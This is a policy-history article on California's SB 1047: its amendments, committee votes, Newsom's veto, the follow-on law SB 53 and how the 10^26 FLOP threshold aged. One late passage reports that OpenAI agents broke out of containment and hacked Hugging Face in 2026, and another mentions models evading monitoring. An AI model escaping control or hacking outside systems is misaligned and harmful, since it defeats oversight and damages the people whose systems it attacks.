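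One of the amendments gave the bill a new definition of artificial intelligence. Dozens of AI bills were moving through the legislature, and California law had no definition of the term. Counsel wanted lawmakers to agree on one first, as they had a few years earlier for "social media platform." The committee's version combined wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, with parts of a definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It described AI as an engineered or machine-based system, possibly with some autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments.

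The new definition made little difference to SB 1047, whose scope depended on computing power and performance. But AB 2885, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, put a slightly reworded version into several California codes.

Another amendment added coauthors, legislators who put their names on a bill to support it. The bill's April 16 version lists Senators Richard Roth and Henry Stern as coauthors. Stern was a member of the Judiciary Committee.

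The remaining amendment deleted the words "in 2024" from the first test for covered models, which corrected the drafting error. The April 16 version still has those words in the second test, where they keep the performance standard at the 2024 level.

The 2024 date was useful in the second test because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model trained in 2025 could match the 2024 standard with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and one trained in 2026 with about 2.8 × 10^24. The 2026 figure is less than a third of what people believed the largest models had used before the hearing. The second test would therefore have covered smaller and smaller training runs, which supports Wiener's claim that the bill could keep up with better methods and gives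 some support to the opponents' fear that it would eventually reach much smaller companies.

If the committee had removed the date from the second test as well, the standard would have been whatever 10^26 FLOP could achieve at the time, and it would have risen as methods improved. A developer using ordinary methods would have needed about 10^26 FLOP to meet it, and the first test already covered anyone above that amount, so the second test would have caught only unusually efficient developers. The date remained until June 5, when the California Legislature printed a version without the second test.

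### The vote

Umberg handed the chair to Scott Wilk, the committee's Republican vice chair, and left. Wahab moved the bill and urged her colleagues to end the discussion and vote. The motion was to pass SB 1047 as amended and send it to the Governmental Organization Committee. The first count was 8 to 0, and the bill needed six ayes. Wilk announced that it had enough votes and left the roll open so that Umberg could add his. Umberg voted aye when the secretary returned to the bill later that afternoon, which made the count 9 to 0.

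The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Committee Roll Calls* (2024) records ayes from nine Democrats: Umberg, Ben Allen, Angelique Ashby, Anna Caballero, Durazo, John Laird, Min, Stern and Wahab. It shows no vote for the committee's two Republicans, Wilk and Niello. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) lists them under "Other," and LegiScan counts them as absent. "Absent" is misleading, because Wilk was running the meeting when the secretary first called the roll, and Niello was running it when the final count came in.

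Not voting had the same effect as voting no, so SB 1047 would have failed with five ayes and no noes if four more senators had abstained. With nine ayes, the two abstentions did not change the outcome, but abstaining let Niello withhold his support without going on record against the bill, as he had said he wanted to do.

Wilk does not explain his abstention in the CalMatters transcript. It was probably deliberate, because he and Niello voted on all 20 other bills on the committee's record for that day. Both were also willing to oppose Wiener, having voted no on SB 957, the bill he presented immediately before SB 1047.

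## What became of the bill and of the points raised at the hearing?

SB 1047 won every later vote, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. The dates and votes below come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a page that tracks the bill's official history.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Ayes–noes | Amended texts that followed |
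|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary | 9–0 | April 8, April 16 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization | 11–0 | April 30 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations | 5–0 | May 16 |
| May 21 | Senate floor | 32–1 | June 5 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | 8–0 | June 20 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary | 9–1 | July 3 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations | 11–3 | August 19, August 22 |
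| August 28 | Assembly floor | 48–16 | none |
| August 29 | Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes | 30–9 | none |
| September 29 | Veto | | |

Early press reports gave the Assembly floor vote as 41 to 9. A bill needs 41 votes to pass there, and members can add their votes after the result is announced, which probably explains why the final count was 48. Overriding the veto would have taken 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill's last Senate vote was above 27, but its Assembly vote was six short of 54, and the legislature did not override the veto.

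### The second hearing

Scott Wilk, who was also vice chair of the Governmental Organization Committee, explained on April 23 why he had abstained in Judiciary. He said a lot of the subject was "over our heads," according to the CalMatters transcript. He had since been reading about AI and preferred to err on the side of safety, because he thought the technology could be very dangerous and Congress was doing nothing. He promised Wiener his vote.

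The hearing was short. Only one other senator, Bob Archuleta, raised a concern, asking whether developers took security seriously enough. Ben Golombek, speaking for CalChamber, repeated its case against the bill. He also complained that "positive safety determinations" were too vague, although Wiener had removed that term from the bill a week earlier.

Wiener began by listing the amendments he had agreed to after his exchange with Umberg. They clarified what counted as covered guidance, the role of the Judicial Council, and how the clauses on good-faith errors and unreasonable determinations fit together. They added punitive damages and deleted the provision on joint and several liability. The Frontier Model Division would also issue guidance to help developers determine whether the bill covered their models. Wiener had also strengthened the whistleblower rules and narrowed the definition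 of a safety incident, although Umberg had not publicly asked for either change.

These changes are the safest to credit to the April 2 hearing, because Wiener himself linked them to it. Most of the bigger changes came later and had other causes.

### The positive safety determination

The March text required developers to decide, before training, whether they could make a positive safety determination. The April 16 version, the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), changed "shall" to "may" and renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption." The test stayed the same, but a developer could skip it, put the safeguards in place and start training. Counsel had already said the bill allowed this, but the new wording made it much clearer.

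In June, the California Assembly's privacy committee proposed eliminating the exemption. This made the bill stricter in one way, because a developer could no longer avoid the main duties by finding its model harmless. It also removed the finding that opponents had called impossible to make.

The enrolled bill, the final text sent to Newsom, required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It barred them from releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if such a risk remained, according to the copy linked by CalMatters. Jess Miers of Chamber of Progress had objected that developers would have to judge a model's risks before they knew what it could do. The final version addressed much of that objection by applying the ban to finished models, but developers still had to write a safety protocol before training, which left them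 some guesswork.

### Guidance and the definition of a covered model

Umberg had called the bill vague about which models it covered and what guidance developers had to follow. The April 16 text mainly addressed the guidance. Wiener dropped the requirement to follow standards issued by standard-setting bodies and practices recognized by academic and nonprofit experts. Developers still had to follow relevant guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Frontier Model Division, along with the best practices of comparable companies. In the final version, the new state board's guidance was no longer mandatory, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a detailed reading of the bill by a blogger who writes about AI.

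The definition of a covered model changed more slowly. In the June 5 version, Wiener dropped the performance test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, attributes his changes after the Senate vote to industry groups' concerns.

Umberg's suggestion that a state body should be able to change the metrics entered the bill later that month, when the Assembly privacy committee's amendments let the Frontier Model Division update the definition of a covered model from 2027. The committee may have reached the idea independently, since Wiener had said in April only that it was worth discussing. The final text gave this job to the Government Operations Agency, which had to issue regulations, with the board's approval, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, according to LegiPlex's *California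 2023-2024 Regular Session*.

The agency could change the computing threshold, but the bill would not cover a model that cost less than $100 million to train, however capable it was. The March text had the opposite weakness, because its fixed performance standard would have covered cheaper and cheaper models over time.

Wiener never promised to amend the bill in response to the claim that it favored large companies, but the final version did limit the exemption for derivative models. It gave a developer's duties to anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model (train it further on new data). The cost threshold protected small companies that adapted open models, but it did not help newcomers that wanted to train a large model from scratch.

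### Umberg's legal points

Wiener removed the provision on joint and several liability, as Umberg had wanted, but such liability remained possible under existing law. Wiener told the second committee that he had removed the provision because existing law already covered it, and that he did not intend to take such liability "out of the equation." In injury and property cases, California law limits each defendant to its own share of damages for things like pain and suffering, but it can still make one defendant pay all of the economic losses. The company in Umberg's example, with 1 percent of the blame, could therefore still have had to pay most of the cost of a wrecked power grid. The separate rule for affiliated companies that had structured themselves to avoid liability remained in the final version of the bill.

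The conflict between the clauses on good-faith errors and unreasonable determinations was clarified in April. It stopped mattering in June, when the exemption was removed along with the determination it depended on.

The Frontier Model Division was originally supposed to draft jury instructions. The enrolled bill instead listed factors for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how it compared with other developers. These were close to the factors the division would have drafted, so the change protected the Judicial Council's role while keeping most of the content.

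Wiener's April 23 list did not include "reasonable cause." The enrolled bill dropped the phrase, so Umberg's question about what it meant no longer applied. The bill also provided that the Attorney General "may" sue over a violation, which removed a duty to sue that neither Umberg nor Wiener had mentioned.

The bill kept punitive damages, but Wiener weakened its civil penalties in August. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, from the campaign for the bill, includes a limit on penalties for violations that did no harm. Under the final text, the Attorney General could collect a penalty only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but could seek an injunction without either. The March version required harm or an imminent threat for an injunction but not for a penalty.

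Umberg had also doubted that California could have everything running by January 1, 2025. The final bill delayed penalties and the first outside audits until 2026, and the new definition of a covered model until 2027. The March text did not include outside audits. The Assembly privacy committee proposed them for 2028, and Wiener later moved them to an earlier date.

### August, and where the companies stood

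The August 15 amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury from the bill. According to the campaign's overview, the amendments came out of talks with industry, academics and open-source developers, and Wiener's office said at the time that several had come from Anthropic. Dave Min's doubts about the state's competence may therefore not explain why the division was removed. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models took over part of the division's work. Its seats included ones for the open-source community, the AI industry, and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

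Anthropic had asked for changes in July. After it got a number of them, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules. The companies' own positions are better evidence of what they wanted than the trade associations' letters in April. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against the bill. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) called this an unusual move.

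### Newsom's reasons

Newsom objected mainly to regulating models by size and cost. In his veto message he wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, yet applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about what AI systems could do and that could change with the technology.

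The first objection was close to Umberg's worry that FLOP would be a poor measure. On April 23, Wiener had given an example that supported it. He warned that in 2022 an AI model had generated tens of thousands of toxic molecules, some as dangerous as the worst nerve agents. That was a small drug-discovery model, far below any threshold in his bill.

If small models can be dangerous, however, the law should arguably cover more models, and Newsom's warning about holding back innovation points the other way. His point about adaptability was also weaker in September than it would have been in April, because the bill had since gained a mechanism for updating its definition.

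The second objection resembled Miers's argument that the state should regulate harmful uses of models instead of their development. That argument works better for harms like a biased hiring decision, where the danger depends on the setting, than for help with biological weapons.

In his veto message, Newsom did not adopt the other doubts raised on April 2. He did not cite Min's fear that California lacked the talent to regulate AI well. Roger Niello had doubted that one state could make a difference, but Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

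### What SB 53 kept and left out

Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach. In July 2025, Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, drawing on their report, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047.

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's 10^26 threshold, whistleblower protections and plan for CalCompute. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to life. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours for every incident.

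SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and its requirements for a shutdown capability and outside audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 puts duties only on developers, while SB 1047 would also have covered computing providers and auditors. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have been up to $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

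Some of these omissions came late. An early version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis (California Assembly, 2025) lists their removal among the changes made to address opposition, along with a higher revenue threshold for the companies with the heaviest duties. The final threshold was $500 million a year. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying.

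Supporters of SB 53 defend it as a way to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and risk serious harm if they act late. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to disclose enough for the state to check those precautions. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

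In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 was meant to gather evidence, but it missed this important incident. The state said that the incident did not meet the law's threshold for a report, according to Pho. The law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and most of its other categories are similarly narrow.

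Wiener said that Newsom should have gone with the original bill. The version the Judiciary Committee heard would probably have required a report if the model was large enough, because it covered any sustained unsafe behavior that no user had asked for. By April 16, Wiener had narrowed this to behavior that materially increased the risk of someone using a hazardous capability. Under that wording, OpenAI would have had more room to argue that no report was required.

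In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing that year, but neither requires developers to be audited, according to Moses (2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and the other creates a registry for them.

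In November Newsom's administration went much further, recommending that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. If lawmakers adopt these recommendations, California will have stronger powers over developers than the bill Newsom vetoed would have given it.

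### How the 10^26 threshold aged

In April 2024, no model was known to have reached the threshold. It seemed likely that the next generation or two would pass it and that the leading models would then stay above it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to OpenAI's proposal for limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan credited the low figures to rapid progress in training methods.

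The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from trial and error, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 also counts a developer's later training toward the 10^26 total. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 therefore fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model, and the law does not require a safety report when Anthropic releases one of them. Anthropic's largest models may well exceed 10^26, and a company that has trained even one such model remains a frontier developer. But the law would not cover at all a rival that got equally good results while always staying below 10^26.

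Umberg was right to worry. Kaplan's disclosure supports the general point made by CalChamber's coalition, which had predicted that the threshold would be obsolete within a year. The disclosure concerns 2026, so it cannot confirm that timing.

The performance test in the March text would have handled this much better. Suppose a company trained a model in 2026 with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold. If methods became six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, they would be 36 times as efficient as in 2024. The model would then match one trained with 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP using 2024 methods, 18 times what the test required. The enrolled version of SB 1047 would have missed the same model because Wiener had removed the test in June and the state could not have changed the threshold before 2027.

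Finding a better number is difficult. Kaplan's figures show three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same pretraining loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, because reinforcement learning had improved the later ones. He warned that limiting only pretraining could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic proposed looking instead at what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they help build their successors.

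SB 53 has only a weak version of the remedy Umberg suggested. Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.
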